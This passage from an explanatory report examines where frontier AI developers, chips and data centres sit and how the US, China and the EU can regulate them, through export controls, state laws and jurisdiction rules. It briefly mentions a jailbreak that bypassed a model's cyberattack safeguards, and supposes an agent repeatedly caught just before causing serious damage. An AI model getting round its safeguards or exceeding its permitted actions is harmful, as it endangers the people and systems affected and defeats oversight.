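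Reversing a completed purchase is difficult because the buyer has already paid the old shareholders and combined the two companies' systems. Barchart reports that Manus's founders considered raising about $1 billion from outside investors to help buy the company back. China got its way even though the buyer was American and Manus was based in Singapore. The travel ban probably mattered more than where Manus was based, since Meta could hardly run the company properly while two of its founders could not leave China.

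## Where developers, data centres and chips are located

Like Manus, frontier developers are spread across borders. A developer's head office, researchers, computers, chip suppliers and customers may all be in different countries, and a government can most easily control those on its own territory.

### Headquarters

Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with five. France, Canada, Britain and Hong Kong have one each. LG AI Research probably produced four of South Korea's five, so the country's third place depends largely on one company. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries counts for both.

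In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg adds up the compute used to train each country's models, dividing a multinational model's compute equally between its countries. The United States and China account for nearly all of the total. This measure is a better guide to the frontier than a count of models, because a small research model adds almost nothing to the total. It leaves out models whose compute nobody has estimated, but there is little doubt that developers' headquarters are highly concentrated.

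Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are the hardest cases to classify. Schwab and colleagues count a country as hosting a frontier developer only if a company based there had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. By outside estimates, neither company had, so they classify France and Canada as "middle powers", along with South Korea and Britain.

A different compute threshold could change the result. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's stricter rules but would not count as a frontier model under California's definition.

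Schwab and colleagues want to distinguish states that can regulate a model while its developer is still making it from states that can't. France and Canada can regulate their own developers' models at that stage, so they are better placed than a country with no developer. But French officials who question Mistral's engineers before a release gain no say over the more capable American and Chinese models that people in France also use.

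### Research offices

Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is in California. Stanford HAI's index lists DeepMind's research under Google. The index credits Britain with only one notable model in 2025, so it evidently assigns most of the lab's work to the United States.

British law applies to Google DeepMind's London offices and the people who work there, so British officials have a way to question the lab that most governments lack. Alphabet controls the lab's budget and decides when to release a model. If Britain made research in London too difficult, Alphabet could move projects to California, although it might lose some of the researchers.

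AI researchers are more spread out than the headquarters of AI companies. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has the most AI researchers and developers, but Switzerland and Singapore have more per head, and China leads in publications and citations. The number of researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. This could help other countries build up their own research, but a country with many good researchers may still have no company that can afford a frontier training run.

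### Chip design and manufacture

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, and most of the rest comes from Google and Amazon. Huawei is the main designer outside the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026.

Chip manufacturing is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip, although its US expansion began operating in 2025. ASML in the Netherlands makes machines that print chips. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which moves large amounts of data in and out quickly. The leading makers of this memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Companies such as ASE in Taiwan and Amkor in the United States package and test the chips.

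The supply chain crosses several borders, but only a few companies can do the work at each step. A developer that loses access to one national market still has many others, whereas Nvidia would have almost nowhere else to have its chips made if TSMC stopped production in Taiwan.

China has tried to reduce this dependence but hasn't eliminated it. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

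### Data centres

The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. This count treats a small server hall and a site with hundreds of thousands of AI chips as one data centre each. Germany (529) and Britain (523) have more data centres than China (449), but *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts China's share of advanced AI computing in 2025 at 14% and the whole EU's at less than 5%.

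Estimates of capacity are more useful, although they measure different things.

| What the estimate measures | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
| AI chips acquired since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% |
| AI chips, by the owner's home country | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% |

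The supercomputer figures come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Epoch AI estimates that the dataset covers 10–20% of world capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues base their figures on Epoch AI's data, so the two sources are not independent. The Federal Reserve (2026) also uses Epoch AI's data, and treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

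Epoch AI based the 72% figure on different evidence, using customs records and domestic production to estimate where chips ended up. Its Chinese figure includes chips made in China. The American share is close to the earlier estimate, which makes it more believable.

The ownership figure for China comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). It excludes smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's recorded total was a little over one million H100-equivalents, out of about 20 million worldwide. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in another 660,000 by then, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding these would raise China's share to between 7% and 13%, with a central estimate of about 8%.

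Chips can end up somewhere other than their recorded destination. In November 2026 the Taiwanese company Gigabyte said it had traced a server with 72 advanced Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data centre, to a customer in Malaysia. According to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026), Gigabyte had shipped the server there legally a year earlier, under an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. Malaysia admits it has no specific law against re-exporting such chips.

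A single server makes no difference to the national totals, but trade records suggest the problem is larger. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

### Why the big sites are in the United States, and what others plan

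Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the lifetime value of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. Cheap land and labour make little difference because most of the money goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. Delays matter far more. A one-year delay would cost an American site about $543 million, compared with $441 million if electricity prices doubled.

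A data centre project is estimated to take about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the United Arab Emirates. Germany is the slowest of the ten countries compared. The estimates are rough because much of the data is private, and the one for the Emirates doesn't allow for delays caused by the war in Iran.

The gap between announced and completed data centres is clearest in Europe. In June 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips, and the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in its planned "AI gigafactories". By December Abilene was running about 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, while the Commission had not yet issued its formal call for proposals. Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that construction of the gigafactories had not begun. They also found that all of Europe's major publicly reported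 AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than the complex Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. They expect a gigawatt-scale site planned in France to match, at best, what the leading companies built years earlier.

The Gulf states have money, energy and governments that can approve projects quickly. The Middle East Institute thinks they could take 5–10% of the world's new AI chips over the next decade. That forecast depends on companies feeling safe enough to build there. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

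*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists computing clusters that SoftBank, Fujitsu and NEC run or have announced in Japan, and facilities at Naver, Kakao, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues say South Korea has no publicly known major AI chip site in operation. Both can be true if the Korean facilities are small by frontier standards. Australia also has no major site known to be running, though it has plans for a gigawatt-scale one.

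The Federal Reserve left China out of its chart of planned AI clusters to 2030 because too little information was available. One Chinese site that Epoch AI has studied, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Data centres will probably spread to more countries, but for now they are nearly as concentrated as the developers.

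### Users and copies of the weights

AI use is the most widely spread part of the supply chain, but it is harder to measure than chips. A clerk in Nairobi might use a British company's software to access an American model running on a server in Ireland. Language limits the spread somewhat. The OECD notes that most models still don't support many languages, and that they perform much worse in the other languages they do support than in English.

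Data centres for inference may be built near users. Privacy and data laws in many countries require some computing to take place within the country, and uses such as live translation need a server nearby. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect these requirements to produce a worldwide network, as they did for ordinary cloud services. A country could then have many AI servers without hosting a frontier training run.

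Countries without much computing or a developer of their own have to import AI as a service. The OECD warns that this exposes them to high prices, interruptions and other countries' export controls.

Published weights can reduce this dependence, because a copy on a local machine keeps working if the developer withdraws its service. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 45 were available through an API, the most common form of release, and unrestricted open weights were the second most common. Copies can be anywhere, and no register shows where they are. Running a large model still takes expensive equipment. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with the usual eight H100s. Small companies can run smaller models themselves, but they will often rent a foreign server for one this large.

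### DeepSeek-V3 across borders

Several countries can be involved in producing one model. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, China, trained DeepSeek-V3 on Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia designed the chips in California and TSMC made them in Taiwan, with memory that probably came from South Korea. The training cluster was almost certainly in China, because Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market.

DeepSeek published its model's weights on the American site Hugging Face. A programmer in Brazil could use the model through DeepSeek's own service, which sends requests to China, or through an American company that runs a copy on its own servers. With enough chips, the programmer could also download the weights and run the model in São Paulo.

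The government with the most control over DeepSeek's model changed over time. Before training, the United States could influence which chips DeepSeek was able to buy. During training, China had power over the company, its staff and probably the building where the model was trained. After the release, China could still order DeepSeek to close its service, but the American copies would have kept running. The United States could have ordered American companies to stop offering the model, and Brazil could have blocked DeepSeek's website, but neither order would have affected a copy already in São Paulo.

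Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so an American order to the company could affect users in every country, including those whose requests go to a data centre outside the United States.

### What each government can control

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country with data centres can tax and inspect them, require them to keep certain data in the country and press their owners to work with local companies. They compare a country that has even a few per cent of the world's capacity to a member of the oil cartel OPEC, because such a country could do real damage by taking that capacity offline.

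The comparison between countries that host data centres and oil states is strongest while computing is scarce and developers cannot move their work elsewhere. But an oil state can sell its oil to someone else, whereas a data centre needs new chips and updated models from abroad to stay useful. A host that switched off a developer's computers would probably lose its next data centre too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that hosting a data centre doesn't automatically bring control over the models trained in it.

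Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have a stronger position because developers can't easily replace what they supply. However, their power is over the equipment for future models. If Taiwan stopped chip exports, existing models would keep running and Taiwan could not change their answers. Stopping exports would also severely damage Taiwan's own economy, so the threat is of little use in a dispute over, say, a developer's safety tests.

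Frontier AI is developed mainly in the United States and China but used across the world. The inputs, such as chips and data centres, are less widely spread than they appear. The United States has most of the leading developers, chip designers and computing capacity, so it can act at almost every stage except chip manufacture. China has the second-largest group of developers but much less computing capacity, and it still depends on foreign suppliers. Most other countries have only users and perhaps a few data centres. Their governments can restrict how people and companies in their territory use a model, but they can get the model itself changed only if the developer wants access to their market enough to comply.

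## What the United States and China can control as home states

A developer's home state has power over it even if the developer sells nothing there, because its offices, records and senior staff are in the country. The United States and China have this power over most frontier developers, although neither requires a licence to train a frontier model.

### What a home state can do

A home state can send officials to a developer's office with a warrant to copy records and question engineers, who face penalties if they lie, while a foreign regulator can write to the developer and ask how it tested a model. In July 2021, officials from seven Chinese agencies moved into the offices of the ride-hailing company Didi for a cybersecurity review. American authorities have similar tools. The FTC compelled OpenAI, Anthropic and their cloud partners to provide information in 2024, and congressional committees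 can subpoena documents and executives.

A home state could also order a developer to stop a training run, and cut the power or prosecute the directors if the developer ignored the order. Stopping a run is easiest when the computers are also in the home state. If an American company trained a model in the Emirates, American officials could not enter the data center, but they could still give orders to the people who decide whether the run continues.

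Licensing would let a government act earlier. Drug companies have to satisfy a regulator before they sell a new medicine, and a government could require the same of frontier developers before they release a model, or before they start training it. The developer would then have to show that its model was safe enough, instead of the government having to find a reason to intervene.

A government needs a legal basis for these controls, at least where courts can overturn an official's order. In the United States, very little federal law sets requirements for frontier developers. When the government wanted to restrict a model in 2026, it used export controls.

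### The order that suspended Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

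The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's account, and the government has not published its evidence.

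On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations, mostly ones that run or defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. It adds that several companies, including Anthropic's investor and competitor Amazon, had reportedly warned the government about jailbreaks.

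National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. The controls could apply inside the United States because the law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, wherever the foreigner is. A company therefore has to consider its foreign staff and any software that automatically sends requests to the model.

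A single letter from the US government was enough to cut off users in every country because Anthropic keeps the model weights private. The order's legal basis remains largely untested because Anthropic complied without contesting it.

The government also influenced a release without a formal order. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had no objection to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". A developer may find such a request hard to refuse if it expects to need the government's goodwill.

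### The federal bill and the voluntary accord

As of early December 2026, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The House sent it to two committees that day (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to introduce it again.

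The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer in the July version. In the table, spending means AI-related development costs over the previous three years, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers listed above it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report serious safety incidents |
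| Large | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Give a licensed outside body continuous access to assess its safeguards |

Judging by its revenue and spending, Anthropic would probably be in the top tier.

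The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing and then go to court. If it ignored an order, it could be penalized up to $10 million per violation per day.

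Under these rules, the government would have had to give Anthropic reasons in June. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. The bill would give the government a power to stop training that it does not clearly have now, and would limit how officials could use it. The Commerce Department might still argue that a jailbreak was an ordinary national security matter and use export controls again.

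For now, the United States has a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI, and an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to use it wherever the law allows.

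Under the accord described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company is meant to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and make sure they don't break into other computer systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. The accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so each company chooses its own auditor or evaluator, and companies could pass very different tests. No law requires companies to keep these commitments.

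### What state laws require

Companies in the United States must also obey the laws of the states where they operate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, so the state's attorney general can sue them in local courts and question witnesses who live nearby. California therefore has many of the powers of a home state over most American frontier developers.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish transparency reports, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic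 risk from models they use only internally. The law protects employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine for a violation is $1 million, which is small for a company with Anthropic's revenue, and the law doesn't let California forbid a release.

New York's RAISE Act applies from January 2027 to developers above the same compute and revenue thresholds. It also requires a safety framework, but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois' SB 315 adds independent audits from 2028. Trahan's office describes the three laws as closely related, so a developer can probably use most of the same paperwork for all of them.

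Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, compared the incident rules in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count. A developer that repeatedly caught an agent just before it did serious damage might never have to tell California.

State laws matter most where Congress has not acted, but they are easier to remove than federal laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a rule called preemption.

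### The dispute over federal override

Technology companies would rather follow one national rule than up to fifty different ones. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most did not concern frontier models, so the figure is a poor measure of the burden on a company like OpenAI. Supporters of state laws reply that Congress has been slow to act, and that removing the laws before Congress replaces them would leave developers with hardly any binding duties.

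In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, Trump tried to achieve something similar without Congress. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

In July 2026, the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that federal rules already override state laws such as Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has authority to remove a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these attempts to override state laws was a statute.

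Federal pressure has still had some effect. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate to oppose a Republican's bill on frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

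Congress is now debating what a federal law would leave to the states. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year limit on state rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan proposed letting states keep laws stricter than the federal one, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes.

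### What the November elections changed

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November 2026. They will chair the committees in both chambers from January, and many of them have promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports.

The election has done more to increase Congress's power to question frontier AI developers than its power to regulate them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. The Democrats will therefore need some Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature, to pass any frontier AI law before 2029.

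Democrats also took full control of six more states and won the attorney general's office in Texas and elsewhere. Texas is home to SpaceX, which owns xAI, and to OpenAI's data centre in Abilene. Texas has no law like SB 53, but the new attorney general could use general consumer protection law against companies there.

### China's rules for public AI services

Unlike the United States, China checks many AI services before the public can use them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) covers three sets of Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI services. The rules on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In practice, this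 requirement applies to almost any general chatbot.

Under official guidance from 2024, the provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions it should not answer. The risks include political content that the state forbids, discrimination, and breaches of privacy or copyright. The assessment mainly covers what the model tells the public, so a model could pass it and still be good at breaking into computer networks.

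In 2026 China added rules for human-like services, such as companion chatbots. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind people after two hours of continuous use that they were talking to a machine, and to have a human take over if someone talked about suicide. It would also have required a security assessment once a service reached a million registered users.

China's generative AI rules don't apply to companies or research institutes that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. DeepSeek could train a far more capable model and use it for its own research without registering it as a public service. Publishing the weights abroad doesn't clearly count as offering a service in China, though a company that put the model into a Chinese app would have to register the app. California's law goes further than China's on internal use, because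 it requires large developers to report on the risks of models they haven't released.

The Chinese state has other ways to influence developers that don't require an AI law. A state-backed investor holds 1% of a key ByteDance subsidiary and has appointed one of its three directors, which gives the state far more say than such a small stake normally would. The state has also imposed a travel ban on two of Manus's founders.

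Outsiders can't easily tell how often Chinese officials direct a developer's research, because a company that received a secret order would be unlikely to publish it. Anthropic, by contrast, announced the directive on Fable 5 the day it arrived. American influence can also be informal. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal that began with his relationship with a former executive of a customer suspected of supplying chips to China. Lau and colleagues report that Trump and his vice president pressed the board to bring him back, which it did 11 days after he resigned.

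### How American law reaches foreign chip factories

The United States can restrict the chips DeepSeek buys, even though it can't inspect DeepSeek's offices. US export controls cover American goods sent abroad and, under the foreign direct product rule, some goods that never enter the United States.

The US foreign direct product rule applies to a foreign-made chip of a covered type if specified American technology or software was used directly to make it, or if the factory or a major piece of its equipment is a product of such technology. Suppose a Chinese company designs an AI chip and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. TSMC uses American machines to deposit and etch the layers, so the finished chip can need an American licence even though every company in the sale is Asian.

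TSMC has good reason to comply, because it can't easily replace its American machines and its largest customers include Nvidia and Apple. In 2020, when the United States extended the rule to more of Huawei's chips, TSMC stopped supplying the company. But a chipmaker may not know who will use its chips. In 2024, chips that TSMC had made for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, were found in Huawei's AI processors.

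The United States now presumes that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise or the designer is on an approved list. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome this presumption and kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also deleted an export category for AI model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 but nobody had enforced.

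A country that can't buy advanced chips may try to make them, so access to ASML's chipmaking machines matters. The Dutch government has never licensed the sale of ASML's most advanced machines to China, and it also restricts some older ones. Chinese factories therefore have to repeat steps on less precise equipment, which raises costs and produces more faulty chips. The United States can pressure ASML directly because its machines contain American parts, but it has mostly worked through the Dutch government.

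### The rules on selling chips to China

American policy on chip sales has changed repeatedly. The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, still allowed Nvidia to sell China a modified chip, the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023 the United States restricted the H800 too. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its more capable H200 to approved Chinese customers.

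By 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100. If most of the approved chips were H200s, they could have nearly doubled China's recorded stock of AI chips at the end of 2025.

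No H200s had shipped to China by May, and Nvidia later said it had stopped the shipments. The Chinese government may also have contributed. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the government had told customs officials not to let H200s in.

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. Export controls stopped them from importing the best chips, but it was much less clear whether the rules allowed them to rent computing power in Malaysia or Singapore. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to several South-East Asian countries suddenly becoming some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips.

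The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, says the November rule will stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Anyone who supplies covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that installed chips can also become subject to the rule if a data centre starts renting them to such companies. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence.

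The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores almost 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s, an estimate that *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) attributes to TechCrunch. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar speed. With 750, the training run would have taken about five months without interruptions. A developer could therefore train a model like V3 while staying below the limit, but too slowly to keep up with the frontier.

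Suppliers must also ask who a data centre's customers are. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule covers computing that another company uses to train or run models for a restricted customer, so a Chinese developer can't avoid it by hiring an intermediary. Advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

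The rule may be open to challenge. The bureau had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no chip or software. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule appears to claim more authority than the bureau had asserted before. The bureau had also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, which makes it harder to argue that it already had that power. Congress could settle the matter. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them to Chinese companies.

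### Whether chip controls slow China down

The strongest evidence that US export controls on chips slow Chinese developers is that Chinese companies have gone to great lengths to get around them, buying smuggled chips and renting others abroad. They would have had little reason to do so if Huawei's chips were as good and as plentiful as American ones. DeepSeek's chief executive has also complained about the ban.

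The same evidence shows that enforcement is weak. American investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer, of smuggling. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed and six other companies to its list of restricted buyers until 23 November 2026.

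Critics argue that export controls speed up the development of substitutes. A Chinese developer that could buy Nvidia chips would have little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. If it can't buy them, it becomes a guaranteed customer for Huawei, and its payments and technical complaints help Huawei improve. The controls also give Chinese engineers a reason to make better use of each chip. If this continues, the United States could lose chip sales and its influence over Chinese developers.

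The incentive is real, but Huawei still produces only a small fraction of what Nvidia does and depends on foreign memory. The controls on chipmaking equipment limit the substitutes as well as the original chips, which critics who look only at Nvidia's lost sales tend to miss. DeepSeek is a more ambiguous case. Scarcity may have encouraged its efficient methods, but it published them, so American developers with far more chips can use them too. V3 is also weak evidence about the current controls, since Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023.

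A shortage of chips doesn't rule out a frontier training run. At 40% of its top speed for 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 100,000 of them would reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month. China has at least ten times as many, though several companies share them. The shortage probably does more to limit how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve. It doesn't give Washington any say over how DeepSeek tests a model or whether it publishes the weights. Only the Chinese government can order DeepSeek to change either practice.

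## How a country's law attaches to a foreign developer

Any country's parliament can pass a law that covers DeepSeek, whether or not it can make the company obey. Other countries and their courts are more likely to respect such a law if some fact, which lawyers call a connecting factor, ties the company to the country that passed it. The factor a legislature chooses determines which foreign developers its law covers.

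| Connecting factor | The tie to the country | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Establishment | An organisation is based there | The EU AI Act covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, wherever the systems come from |
| Placing a model on the market | A developer supplies its model there | The EU AI Act covers American and Chinese developers that supply models in the EU |
| Use of the output | Someone there uses what an AI system produces | The EU AI Act covers a foreign firm whose system screens job applicants for a German employer |
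| Harm felt there | Conduct abroad affects people or markets there | South Korea's AI Basic Act covers acts abroad that affect Korean users |
| Location of computing | The computers are there | The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive makes larger data centres in the EU report their energy use, whoever rents them |
| Origin of inputs | A product depends on the country's technology | The US foreign direct product rule covers chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with American machines |

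*Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) lists nationality, alongside effects and market access, as an established ground for applying a country's law beyond its borders. The American order on Claude Fable 5 depended on users' nationality.

### From territory to effects

International law starts from the territorial principle, which lets a state make rules for what happens within its borders. This principle is hard to apply when someone acts in one country and the consequences occur in another.

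In August 1926 the French steamer Lotus collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish citizens died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France argued that only a French court could try him. The Permanent Court of International Justice split six to six in 1927, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, so the officer's mistake had taken effect in Turkey even though he made it on a French ship.

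The Lotus judgment also distinguished a state's power to make laws from its power to enforce them. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide freedom to apply its laws to people and events abroad unless international law forbids it. Treaties have since reversed the outcome for collisions at sea, and many lawyers now think a state needs a genuine link to whatever it regulates abroad. Hardly anyone disputes the ban on enforcing one country's laws inside another without permission.

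In the Alcoa case of 1945, an American appeals court considered foreign aluminium producers that had agreed abroad to limit their output. Judge Learned Hand held that American competition law applied if the producers intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. This rule became known as the effects doctrine.

The EU's highest court accepted in Intel v Commission in 2017 that EU competition law can cover conduct abroad because of its effects in the EU. The European Commission had fined Intel €1.06 billion for paying computer makers to avoid a rival's chips. One of them, Lenovo, bought its chips in China for computers it built there, and Intel argued that EU law didn't cover that deal. The court disagreed, holding it was enough that Intel's conduct, taken as a whole, would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the EU. Intel later got the fine annulled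 on other grounds.

The doctrine fits market power better than most AI harms. If foreign developers fix prices, European customers pay more as a direct result. But if a criminal uses a foreign model to attack a hospital in Lyon, the harm also depends on the criminal's decision, so a court might not consider it an immediate and foreseeable effect of releasing the model. A legislature can avoid this problem by tying its law to the supply of the model, which is much easier to prove.

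### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) sets out three main ways the EU AI Act can cover a foreign company. The Act applies if the company places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or puts a system into service there. It also applies if the company uses an AI system at a place of business in the EU, or if it provides or uses a system abroad whose output is used in the EU.

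"Placing on the market" means making a model or system available in the EU for the first time, wherever the company is based. The supply has to be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free of charge.

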